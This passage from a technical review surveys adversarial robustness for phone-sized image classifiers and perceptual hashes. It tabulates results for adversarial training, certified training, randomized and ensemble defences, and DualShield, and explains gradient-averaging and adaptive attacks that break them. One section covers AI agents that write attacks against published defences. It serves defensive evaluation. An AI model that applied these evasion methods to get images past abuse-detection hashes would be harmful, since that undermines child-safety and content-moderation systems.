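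Publishing this rule does no harm. Anyone can see that the only way to get the bad picture past it is to lower the first pixel by 0.1. But the rule is less accurate because it ignores most of the picture. For example, it flags the picture (0.55, 0.6, 0.2, 0.7), which the original detector would have passed with a score of −0.8. If that picture is harmless, the robust detector has made a mistake that the original would have avoided.

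### What a leak costs a robust network

In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked a robust ResNet-18 both with and without its weights. The network has about 11 million weights and sorts the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test set, into ten categories. It classified 66% to 67% of the pictures correctly when the attacker built alterations of up to 8/255 using other robust networks. When the attacker used the ResNet-18's own weights, accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 56%. For the ordinary phone models in the first section, having the weights raised the attacker's success rate from between 2% and 41% to at least 96%.

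### Results for phone-sized networks

A robust network must give the same answer for a picture and for every version of it in which each pixel changes by no more than a small set amount. This takes a more complicated function than classifying only the original picture correctly, and a small network may not have the capacity for it. Robust distillation tries to get around this by training a large robust network, the teacher, and then training a small one, the student, to imitate it. The teacher's answer, such as 70% cat and 25% dog, carries more information than a bare label because it includes how confident the student should be and which wrong labels are nearly right.

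In Li and colleagues' version, the developer searches for two alterations of each training picture. The first makes the student's answer differ as much as possible from the teacher's. The second must leave the teacher at least as confident of the correct answer as it was on the original picture. The developer then trains the student to match its answer on the first altered picture to the teacher's answers on both.

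The table gives Li and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, along with the usual approximate sizes of these networks. The last column is the share of pictures each network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, run with full access to the weights.

| Network | Weights | Training | Unaltered pictures | After AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
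| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | Ordinary | 91.82% | 0.00% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | Adversarial | 79.99% | 45.11% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | Robust distillation | 82.19% | 50.86% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | Ordinary | 95.28% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | Adversarial | 82.50% | 48.04% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | Robust distillation | 82.96% | 52.46% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (teacher) | 46 million | Adversarial | 84.75% | 54.33% |

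The smallest network is within 3.5 points of a teacher twenty times its size. Part of the improvement over plain adversarial training comes from the better method used to train the teacher. Training MobileNetV2 directly with that method gave 47.12%, so distillation closed about half of the remaining gap to the teacher.

The choice of attack matters when comparing such scores. The adversarially trained MobileNetV2 appeared to be right 49.23% of the time under projected gradient descent alone, four percentage points more than under AutoAttack.

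Differences between the best distillation methods are too small to help a vendor choose among them. Li and colleagues' method beat the next best by 0.58 points on MobileNetV2, and *CARD* (2026) reports AutoAttack gains of 0.17 and 0.20 points for ResNet-18. A score near 50% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a standard error of about half a point.

The choice of teacher can matter much more, and a highly robust teacher may be a bad one. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) classes a network that scores 63.38% under AutoAttack as a "bad teacher", although it scores nine points higher than Li and colleagues' teacher. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), an established distillation method brought a ResNet-18 to 44.42% with one strong teacher but only 40.57% with another, slightly below the 40.85% from adversarial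 training without a teacher. A vendor therefore has to attack the student itself to measure its robustness, because the teacher's score is a poor predictor of it.

Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training because every update needs its own attack. In *CertPHash*, a study of image hashes, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 3 million weights on one data-centre graphics card. Ordinary training took 1.2 hours and adversarial training took 6.5 hours, mainly because it needed four times as many passes through the data. That is practical for a network small enough for a phone. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes "robust overfitting", in which accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls as training continues. A developer therefore has to keep testing the network on attacked pictures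 held back from training, and save it when accuracy peaks.

A robust accuracy of about 50% is a poor defence when attackers can test altered pictures on their own phones and use only those that fool the model. The tests count any wrong label as a successful attack, so forcing a specific match would be harder than these scores imply.

### Large networks on the public benchmarks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 of its adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. These are the most robust models on three of its tests:

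| Test | Budget | Unaltered pictures | After AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The last column slightly overstates how much robustness lowers scores, because the best ordinary models often have a different architecture from the robust ones. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary networks with identical architectures, the robust ones scored 4 to 14 points lower on average, depending on the test.

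None of these leading models would suit a phone. The top CIFAR-10 model has more than a hundred times as many weights as MobileNetV2. In Li and colleagues' experiments, MobileNetV2's best score was 50.86% on CIFAR-10 and 27.66% on CIFAR-100. Size doesn't explain the whole difference, since about a quarter of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models at this budget used extra training data.

The best scores have been rising more slowly. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that the best CIFAR-10 score rose from 44% for an early adversarially trained network to 71% six years later. The current leader dates from 2024, and Bunzel found nothing newer on the leaderboard. More computation helps less in adversarial training than in ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024)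 estimates that matching people, who get about 90% of the attacked pictures right, would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre graphics cards.

Small networks can do very badly on ImageNet. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) lists a robust DenseNet121 with 8.1 million weights that classified 63.51% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 13.30% after a projected gradient descent attack with a budget of 4. A network more than five times its size did no better in the same tests, so most of the gap between their scores and the leaderboard's is probably due to how the networks were trained.

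The paper's main finding is that robust networks are better than ordinary ones as a base for building attacks on other models. If a vendor keeps a second model on a server, hardening the phone's network could therefore help someone who has copied it attack the server's model, which is another reason to build the two differently.

### Pruning and rounding

Vendors often compress a network before shipping it, by pruning (removing the least important connections) or quantization (rounding the weights to fewer bits). Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested compressed and uncompressed versions of small networks that interpret brain signals. An attacker with the weights reduced one network's accuracy to between 22% and 24%, whether the researchers had left it uncompressed, pruned half its connections or quantized its weights to 8 bits.

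*Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites earlier studies in which networks rounded to 8 bits for small devices resisted some attacks better than the full-precision originals, but objects that those studies only reused attacks designed for ordinary networks. Rounding also turns a smooth function into a staircase that is flat almost everywhere, so a gradient attack may fail because it has no slope to follow, even though the network is no harder to fool. Rehman and Shafique got around this by attacking a simulation of the 8-bit network that had usable gradients. The simulation's predictions matched the real network's 95% to 98% of the time.

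*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues the opposite, that rounding errors combine with the attacker's changes at each layer and amplify them. That could happen, but the attacker doesn't control the rounding errors, which seem as likely to cancel a change as to reinforce it. The brain-signal networks showed no such amplification. *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026) tests a way of making each device's model different. In its tests, rounding to 16 bits reduced protection slightly at a middle setting, from 58.34% to 55.30%, but the rounded models did better at stronger settings.

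Compression therefore looks like a minor risk, but brain signals differ greatly from photographs, so the result may not carry over from one to the other. A vendor should attack the compressed file it will ship rather than rely on a score measured before the weights were rounded.

### Training a hash

Adversarial training is easy to get wrong for an image hash because, unlike a classifier's label, a hash has no single correct value for each picture. It only has to be similar for similar pictures. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* first trained its hash, DINOHash, to give an altered picture the same hash as the original. The network learned to give every picture the same hash, which met that goal perfectly. The paper then trained the network to match the altered picture's hash to the one the original picture had received before adversarial training, and this preserved the differences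 between pictures.

*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* reports that DINOHash scored 64.8% under attack at 8/255, compared with 0.0% for NeuralHash. The results table gives no unit. If the score is the share of hash bits that survive, the attacker still flips about 34 of the 96 bits, while the paper's example lookup tolerates only about 8. DINOHash also scored slightly lower (62.0%) at the smaller budget of 4/255, which suggests that the attack wasn't finding the worst alterations. Better evidence is needed for the claim that adversarial training makes attacks extremely difficult.

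DINOHash is also large for a phone. It builds on a general vision network with about 86 million weights, compared with NeuralHash's 2 million. DINOHash doesn't depend on secret weights, because its developers have published it for anyone to use, including as a package for web developers, according to the *DINOHash* workshop abstract. *ARIA Adversarially Robust Image Attribution for Content Provenance* (2022) had already used adversarial training for image hashes, at about twice the usual training time, although DINOHash's developers describe their training scheme as the first for perceptual hashes.

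### Interval bounds and CertPHash

A model that resists every attack tried so far may still fail against an untried one. One way to prove that no attack can succeed is to use interval bounds. The developer starts with the range of values each pixel could take within the attack budget, then calculates the resulting range for each number at every layer of the network. If the final range lies entirely on the correct side of the threshold, no alteration within the budget can change the model's classification.

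The interval method's ranges always contain every value an attack can produce, but they are often too wide. Suppose a network reads two pixels, computes *u* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *v* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and flags a picture if *u* + *v* is above 0.7. Both pixels are 0.5, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. Then *u* lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and *v* between −0.2 and 0.2, so the interval method puts the sum between 0.6 and 1.4. Because 0.6 is below the threshold, the method can't prove that the picture will stay flagged. But *u* + *v* equals 2*x*₁, which never falls below 0.8, so no attack can succeed. The method bounds *u* and *v* separately, so it doesn't account for *x*₂ cancelling out. If the network computed 2*x*₁ directly, it would classify every picture the same way, and the interval method would give a proof.

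A large network has thousands of such cancellations in each layer, and ordinary adversarial training does nothing to remove them. It can therefore produce a network that resists attacks but yields no proof. CertPHash puts the bounds into the training loss, so the network learns weights that are easy to prove things about. Yang and colleagues train it to imitate an existing hash, such as PhotoDNA or PDQ, with a loss of three parts:

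$$L = L_{\text{evasion}} + \lambda L_{\text{collision}} + \mu L_{\text{func}}$$

The anti-evasion loss is an upper bound on how far any allowed alteration can move a picture's hash from its target. The anti-collision loss uses a lower bound on the distance between the hashes of two different pictures, and adds a penalty if alterations could bring those hashes close enough to match. The functionality loss keeps the ranges narrow and the network balanced while the developer raises the alteration budget from zero to its full size. The developer then removes this loss.

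Yang and colleagues report that CertPHash achieves 100% certified no-evasion at a perturbation size of 8/255, against 0.01% for ordinary adversarial training, using a network of 3 million weights on everyday photographs shrunk to 64 pixels square. They tested no-collision on a four-layer network and handwritten digits, because the method for proving it doesn't scale to larger networks, and report 95% against 0% for ordinary adversarial training at the same perturbation size.

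The table compares the proofs with actual attacks by someone who has the weights. The attacks could exceed the training budget, and the researchers made them strong enough to succeed nearly every time against models with ordinary training.

| Result | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CertPHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos: proved safe from evasion | 0% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Photos: evaded by attack | 89.24% | 68.80% | 1.01% |
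| Photos: forced match by attack | 89.75% | 21.73% | 18.69% |
| Digits: proved safe from evasion | 0% | 0% | 99.90% |
| Digits: evaded by attack | 99.12% | 19.60% | 0% |
| Digits: proved safe from forced matches | 0% | 0% | 95.41% |
| Digits: forced match by attack | 100% | 56.99% | 21.36% |

For digits, adversarial training gave no proof of safety from evasion at 8/255, yet a stronger attack still failed about 80% of the time. The gap between 100% and 0.01% is so large mostly because of what one can prove. CertPHash also resists evasion much better in practice, but against forced matches on photographs it was only three points better than adversarial training.

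The last two rows seem inconsistent, because an attack shouldn't succeed on 21.36% of the digits if 95.41% are provably safe from forced matches. The difference probably arises because the proof covers only alterations within 96 steps per pixel of each test picture, and compares test pictures only with one another. Someone forcing a match can start from a picture far outside that region, so the 95.41% figure is a poor measure of the danger of being framed.

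### How CertPHash handles ordinary edits

Yang and colleagues also found that CertPHash is more robust than existing hashes to harmless edits such as cropping and compression. They scored each hash on how reliably it places a picture closer to its own edited copy than to other pictures, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance. Across 16 kinds of edit, CertPHash averaged 0.98, PhotoDNA 0.93, PDQ 0.92 and NeuralHash 0.84.

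Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *RD-PHash*. They tested a version of CertPHash that imitates PDQ and found that it became noticeably less reliable as the brightness or contrast of pictures increased, while PDQ itself stayed reliable. It also resisted attacks barely better than PDQ. Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but both studies may be right, since Yang and colleagues mainly used a version that imitates PhotoDNA in their tests on photographs.

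A more serious finding is that the trained network uses less of the hash. A bit carries the most information (an entropy of 1) when it is 1 for half of all pictures. On a thousand photographs, the average entropy was 1.00 for PDQ's bits and 0.43 for those of the CertPHash version trained at a budget of 8. A bit with entropy *H* differs between two random pictures with a probability of at most *H*/2, so two unrelated pictures would differ on average in at most 55 of CertPHash's 256 bits. Yang and colleagues count PDQ hashes as a match if they differ by up to 90 bits. The comparison is rough because CertPHash outputs numbers that have to be rounded to bits, but it suggests that many unrelated pictures would match at that threshold. DINOHash's developers ran into a more severe form of this collapse. A hash that hardly varies is very hard to evade, but a vendor who tightened the threshold to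 separate pictures again would lose some of that resistance.

Jiang and colleagues suggest a fix for PDQ that needs no training. PDQ computes each bit from a coefficient that describes part of the picture's pattern, and most of these coefficients lie close to the point where the bit flips. Mixing them with a fixed random rotation spreads the picture's information more evenly, so fewer bits are easy to flip. In tests that included an attacker who knew the rotation, this reduced flipped bits by up to 71%. The researchers didn't test forced matches.

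### Attackers who ignore the budget

The main objection to all these results is that real attackers don't have to stay within the tests' limit on how much an image can be changed. Someone who wants to get a picture past a detector can change some pixels by 50 steps, crop it, mirror it or paste a banner across it. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models using several measures of the size of a change, and found serious failures that tests using only one measure had missed.

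For some networks, protection also falls quickly as the attack budget grows. The DenseNet121 in *Defense That Attacks* correctly classified 48.01% of images at a budget of 1, 21.54% at 3 and 8.14% at 5. A vendor who quoted only the first figure would badly mislead customers.

But adversarial training still gives some protection against changes larger than the training budget. Yang and colleagues altered 6,000 celebrity portraits to make their hashes match those of pornographic pictures. Against a CertPHash network trained at 8/255, the attack never succeeded at 8/255, but it succeeded 0.04% of the time at 16/255 and 21.28% at 32/255. Even against a network trained at only 1/255, it succeeded just 2.15% of the time at 16/255. The attacks on photographs in the CertPHash table also used a different measure of size from the training, and evasion still succeeded only 1.01% of the time.

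An unlimited budget would not make sense as a standard either, because an attacker could then replace the picture with a different one. Even at 8/255, roughly 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures in the scaling study no longer fit their original label. These pictures are only 32 pixels square, so a small change per pixel can alter what they show. Larger photographs can be changed more before that happens.

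Developers can also train on other kinds of change, as Yang and colleagues did by applying random rotations, crops, flips, colour shifts and compression. With up to two such edits per training picture, the network made almost no false matches, but with up to five, the false-match rate rose to between 4% and 10%. Even with this training, CertPHash scored only 0.76 for mirrored copies on the test with pornographic pictures, so someone might evade it by flipping the picture, without the weights or any calculation.

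How much the objection matters depends on whom the attacker has to fool. Training that makes the attacker add visible noise defends against forced matches, because those images have to get past the victim and perhaps a reviewer. It may not stop people from hiding their own pictures, because they and the people they share them with may not mind a mirrored or grainy copy.

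## Laboratory tests of randomized and ensemble inference

Randomized and ensemble defences mostly change how a system uses a network, not how the developer trains it. The system either draws fresh randomness each time it classifies an image or combines the answers of several models. Some of these designs work with a model the vendor already has, and their inventors have often reported more robustness than adversarial training gives. Most of those results did not hold when someone attacked the design with full knowledge of how it worked.

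There are four main designs:

- Random input transformations. The system resizes, blurs or otherwise edits the picture at random before classifying it. Barrage of Random Transforms, or BaRT, draws on 30 kinds of edit and applies its selection in random order.
- Noise inside the network. Random Self-Ensemble adds random numbers to the values that pass between layers, while stochastic activation pruning sets some of those values to zero.
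- Random choice among models. The system picks one of several models for each picture, like the coin toss between two detectors in the section on mathematical results.
- Voting ensembles. Several models judge every picture, and the system averages their answers or takes a majority.

A system can also run a randomized network many times on one picture and take a vote. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) found that a vote over 50 noisy passes was about eight percentage points more accurate than a single pass against weak attacks, but less accurate against strong ones. A strong attack probably fools most noisy versions of the network, so the vote is usually wrong, while a single pass is sometimes right by chance.

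### Averaging gradients over the randomness

A gradient attack follows the slope of the network's loss, and a random defence changes that slope at every step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, pointed out that this can hide a network's weak points from an attack program without removing them. To attack such networks they used expectation over transformation, which replaces the gradient from one random draw with an average over many:

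$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here *t* is the random transformation and *f* is the network's output. The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by drawing *k* transformations, computing a gradient for each and averaging them. The attacker takes a small step along that average, makes new draws and repeats. The attacker needs the weights and the rule for making draws, both of which are on the phone, but doesn't need to know which draw the phone will make when it processes the finished input. Against stochastic activation pruning, ten draws per step were enough.

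A random version of the four-pixel detector from the first section replaces one pixel, chosen at random, with mid-grey (0.5) before computing the score. The pixel's original value then has no effect on the score, so each draw gives a gradient with one weight set to zero, such as (0, −1, 3, −2). The average over all four draws is (1.5, −0.75, 2.25, −1.5), which has the same signs as the full set of weights, so the attacker knows which way to push every pixel. The table shows the scores for the bad picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7). The detector flags a picture when its score is above zero.

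| Pixel replaced | Unaltered picture | Every pixel moved by 0.06 | Every pixel moved by 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | −0.16 | −0.64 |
| Second | 0.30 | −0.12 | −0.68 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.04 |

A change of 0.06, which always fools the original detector, now works half the time, and a change of 0.14 works on every draw. An attacker who relied on the single gradient (0, −1, 3, −2) would not change the first pixel, so at 0.14 the detector would still catch the picture whenever it replaced the fourth pixel.

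This toy detector has only four possible draws, but far more may not help much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that an alteration which works on a moderate number of draws often works on new ones too.

Some random edits, such as JPEG compression, have no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the edit normally and substituting a smooth approximation of it only when computing the gradient. Compression returns nearly the same picture, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the picture had not changed.

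### Random defences re-tested

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers had argued that these defences would resist attackers who had the weights. Seven relied on hiding gradients, and the researchers broke six completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training and held up.

Developers then began testing their own designs with adaptive attacks, but the attacks were often too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen later defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and found all of them less robust than reported. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) did the same for BaRT and for a version they had tuned. The table gives the share of pictures each random design still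 classified correctly under attack.

| Random design | Test pictures | Earlier result | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the picture from random pixels or borrowed patches | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| ME-Net (drops random pixels and fills them in) | CIFAR-10 | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup Inference (blends in random other pictures) | CIFAR-10 | About 57% | 43.9% |
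| BaRT, as rebuilt by Sitawarin and colleagues | Imagenette | 52.3% | 25.2% |
| Tuned random transformations | Imagenette | 70.8% | 6.3% |

Imagenette is a ten-category subset of ImageNet. In the two Imagenette rows, the "earlier result" comes from re-running the kind of attack researchers had previously relied on.

The paper that proposed random resizing dismissed an attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted it as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten random draws.

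Mixup Inference does better than the other designs in the table mostly because its developers had adversarially trained the underlying network. That network scored 42.5% without any blending, and adding the random blending improved the score by almost nothing.

Randomness can undo some of the benefit of adversarial training. ME-Net combined with adversarial training scored 32%, while the same architecture with adversarial training alone scores over 40%. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used during training was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one. Sitawarin and colleagues found the same problem. On Imagenette, their random defence scored only 8.7% with adversarial training, compared with 37.1% for an adversarially trained network without randomness. Their attack needed more than a thousand steps to reach full strength against the random defence, which is far too slow to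 repeat for every training picture.

The drop from 70.8% to 6.3% came from a better way of averaging. The usual method computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the network's raw scores first and computed one loss from the result, which made the gradient vary less between draws. They also used an optimiser that carries over some of its direction from earlier steps. If σ is the typical error in a gradient estimate, then under standard assumptions the attack's remaining error after *T* steps shrinks in proportion to

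$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

When σ is large, the second term dominates, and halving the error takes four times as many steps. A short attack on a noisy defence may therefore fail only because it took too few steps. The better attack gained much less on CIFAR-10, where it lowered accuracy from 33.8% to 29.9%.

AutoAttack, the standard test from the previous section, was even less effective than the usual method, leaving the tuned defence at 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette. It stops working on a picture as soon as the network misclassifies it. That makes sense for a fixed network, but a random one may have made the mistake by chance and could classify the same picture correctly next time.

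Tramèr and colleagues also tested a defence for speech recognition, one of the most common jobs for an on-device model. The defence transcribes a recording twice, once whole and once cut off at a random point, and raises an alarm if the transcripts disagree. The researchers built recordings that evaded the defence at three cut-off points at once, and these generally evaded it at the points in between too. The median change needed to a recording rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 sound levels.

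### Attacking an ensemble as one network

An attacker who has all the members of a voting ensemble can treat them as a single large network. The simplest joint attack averages the members' outputs and follows the gradient of the loss on that average:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x+\delta),\ y\right)$$

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested three ensembles on CIFAR-10. One of them, Ensemble Diversity, trains its members to disagree about which wrong answers are most likely, so that one alteration is less likely to fool them all. The original paper reported 48.4% accuracy under attacks of up to 0.01 per colour value (about 2.5 steps out of 255). Tripling the attack's step size lowered this to 26%, and running it for 250 rounds instead of ten lowered it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a second type of attack brought it to zero. The original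 paper had used several attacks, but they were nearly the same algorithm and were all stopped too early.

In an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, each member learns a different yes-or-no question about the categories, and the system picks the category whose pattern best matches the members' answers. Researchers reduced its accuracy under attack from the reported 57% to below 20% by removing some steps that made the gradients numerically unstable and using a different loss. They reduced it to under 5% by targeting each wrong category in turn from several random starting points.

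EMPIR is the most relevant of the three to phones because two of its three members use 4-bit and 2-bit weights, which together add only about a fifth to the storage of one ordinary 32-bit network. EMPIR's developers reported 13.5% accuracy against changes of up to 0.1. The simple averaging attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% with changes of up to 0.031, less than a third as large.

When a system chose among models at random, Dbouk and Shanbhag had to attack the models one by one, as the section on mathematical results described. Each type of ensemble needs an attack that fits how it combines its members.

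### The dispute over Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, revived hopes for this approach. Their network takes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, stacked into one input. Small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers each give an answer, and a rule called CrossMax combines the answers while limiting any one layer's influence. This takes a single pass through the network, so it would suit a phone much better than a vote over many passes. The paper reported 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training.

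Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network from its public code, which gives somewhat lower scores than the original paper's larger models. They improved the attack in stages and tested it on 100 pictures, with changes of up to 8/255.

| Attack | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
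| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, built on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 came from building the attack on a copy of the network that used a plain average instead of CrossMax. CrossMax had made the gradient misleading, but pictures that fooled the copy also fooled the real network. Testing the original attack on a network with a retrained last layer would have exposed the problem earlier. The retraining guarantees that every picture has a successful alteration nearby, but the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

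The first version of this re-test reported almost no remaining robustness, but it had a serious error of its own. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack restarted up to 20 times from an already altered picture. Each round stayed within the limit of 8/255, but the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the mistake, and the table gives their corrected results. They now save the altered pictures and check them with a separate program. Any vendor who commissions such a test should require the same.

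Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the network. This is compatible with 14% for the public version, and both are far below 48%. Fort argues that some successful attacks also change what people see. A lecture audience shown two altered pictures and a short list of categories chose the same wrong answers as the network. Fort may be right about some of these tiny pictures, but two examples aren't enough to explain a drop of more than 30 points.

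*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the same history and concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, proofs and practical robustness.

### AI agents that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on this task. An agent receives a defence's paper and code, and must write a program that generates images to fool the defence. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from published research and 24 that Google had rewritten as teaching exercises.

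An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research implementations. The agent that did best on the research implementations succeeded on 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Not all of these successes are definitive breaks, since the researchers may have run some defences with poor settings. The exercises were simplified versions of real defences, so much of the difficulty of the research implementations seems to have come from messy code rather than the ideas behind the defences. The figures date from March 2025. Language models have become much better programmers since, so a vendor should expect a current agent to do considerably better.

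A leaked phone model is well suited to attack by such an agent, which has the weights, can run the code as often as it needs to and can tell immediately whether an attack has worked. If a design is merely awkward to attack, it protects the model only while the attack takes a lot of work. The same caution applies outside image recognition. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that text-based defences for AI agents have looked robust against fixed attacks and then failed against tailored ones.

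Vendors can run attack agents before release too, and will learn more if the design is easy to evaluate. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend random edits with exact gradients for this reason. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests running the attack with the randomness switched off first. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty, and the tester should fix it before turning the randomness back on.

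### DualShield

The strongest recent result in favour of randomness comes from *Double Down on Defense*, published in August 2026. Its method, DualShield, protects an existing image hash against evasion without retraining it. The intended user is an online platform that wants to recognise altered copies of known pictures, and DualShield protects each picture in two stages:

1. Before publishing a picture, the platform alters it slightly, by at most 16/255 per colour value. An optimisation program chooses changes that make the picture's near-duplicates match it by a wide margin, even under noise and attack, while unrelated pictures still don't match. The platform publishes this hardened version and keeps it as the reference.
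2. When someone uploads a picture, the platform adds fresh random noise to both the upload and the reference, hashes the two and compares them. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

The researchers tested eight hashes, including NeuralHash, each on 300 pairs of pictures. They counted two hashes as a match if at most 20% of the bits differed. The attacker knew the hash, the threshold and the defence, but not the noise, which the platform drew. Averaged over all hashes and three attack sizes, the defence cut the evasion rate from 98.6% to 11.8% for an attacker with the weights, and from 20.6% to 1.3% for an attacker who saw only outputs.

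The table shows the results for attackers who have the weights. "Length" is again the Euclidean length of the change, with colour values running from 0 to 1. The second column gives the equivalent typical change per colour value, in units of 1/255.

| Attack length | Typical change | No defence | Voting only | Voting and hardening | NeuralHash, voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 steps | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.1% | 43.7% |
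| 90 | 26 steps | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% | 76.0% |
| 180 | 52 steps | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% | 94.3% |

Even the smallest attack makes changes that are clearly visible in many pictures, and the largest badly degrades them. If later tests confirm the result at length 40, DualShield would force evaders to spoil their pictures, which few defences in this section can do.

Hardening accounts for much of the benefit, and a platform can harden only pictures it handles before publication. A photo agency or an AI image generator could do this, but a child-safety organisation can't harden abuse images that are already circulating. Only voting would protect those, and NeuralHash with voting alone still missed 71% of the attacked pictures on average. Hardening the organisation's stored copy might help, but the paper tests only attackers who start from the hardened picture.

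The average also includes a hash that doesn't work, the version of CertPHash that imitates PDQ. As the previous section described, this version's bits hardly vary between pictures. In these tests it matched all 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures, so its perfect score against evasion is meaningless. When the average excludes it, evasion still falls sharply, from 99.2% to 13.5%.

The researchers counted accidental matches between unrelated pictures and found none for NeuralHash in 2,000 pairs. This shows only that the rate is probably below 0.15%, which is far too loose a bound for a system that compares every photo with a list of 100,000. They did not try to force a match, as someone framing a victim would by altering an innocent picture. A tolerance of 19 bits out of 96 makes this easier than it would be if an exact match were required.

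DualShield also comes with a certificate that no change shorter than about 0.3 can turn a match into a non-match. The attack lengths, measured on the same scale, run from 40 to 180, so even the smallest is more than 130 times the certified radius. A change of 0.3 spread evenly over a picture 512 pixels square moves each colour value by less than a tenth of one step. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the attacks in the table. It also gives little information about the hashes, because the platform's settings cap the radius. The platform uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and estimates the vote from 5,000 comparisons. Even if all 5,000 agree, the formula from the section on mathematical results gives at most 0.2993, and seven of the eight hashes averaged exactly that. Reaching 0.4 at the same noise level would take about 220,000 unanimous comparisons.

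The attacks may have been too weak. The paper describes projected gradient descent with 300 steps and three restarts, but mentions no averaging over the matching noise. It also says the attack stopped at its first success, the same practice that made AutoAttack misleading for random transformations. The attacker without the weights had only 1,500 queries per picture and evaded even unprotected hashes only 20.6% of the time, whereas Jain and colleagues' attack, with up to 8 million queries, almost never failed. Given the record of earlier defences, the 11.8% figure needs an independent re-test before a vendor relies on it.

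Hardening and voting can also make a system easier to evade with simple edits, which don't require the weights. For a hash called SSCD, cutting 10% off each side length of the picture evaded the protected system 79% of the time, compared with 2% for the original system. Rotating the picture by two degrees worked 69% of the time. For NeuralHash, the same crop worked 27% of the time, up from zero.

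### When the attacker's phone draws the noise

DualShield assumes that the attacker can't influence the noise. That holds on a platform's server, but not on the attacker's own phone. There, besides retrying until a picture passes, they can read the noise or modify the app to keep the noise at zero, which leaves the model undefended.

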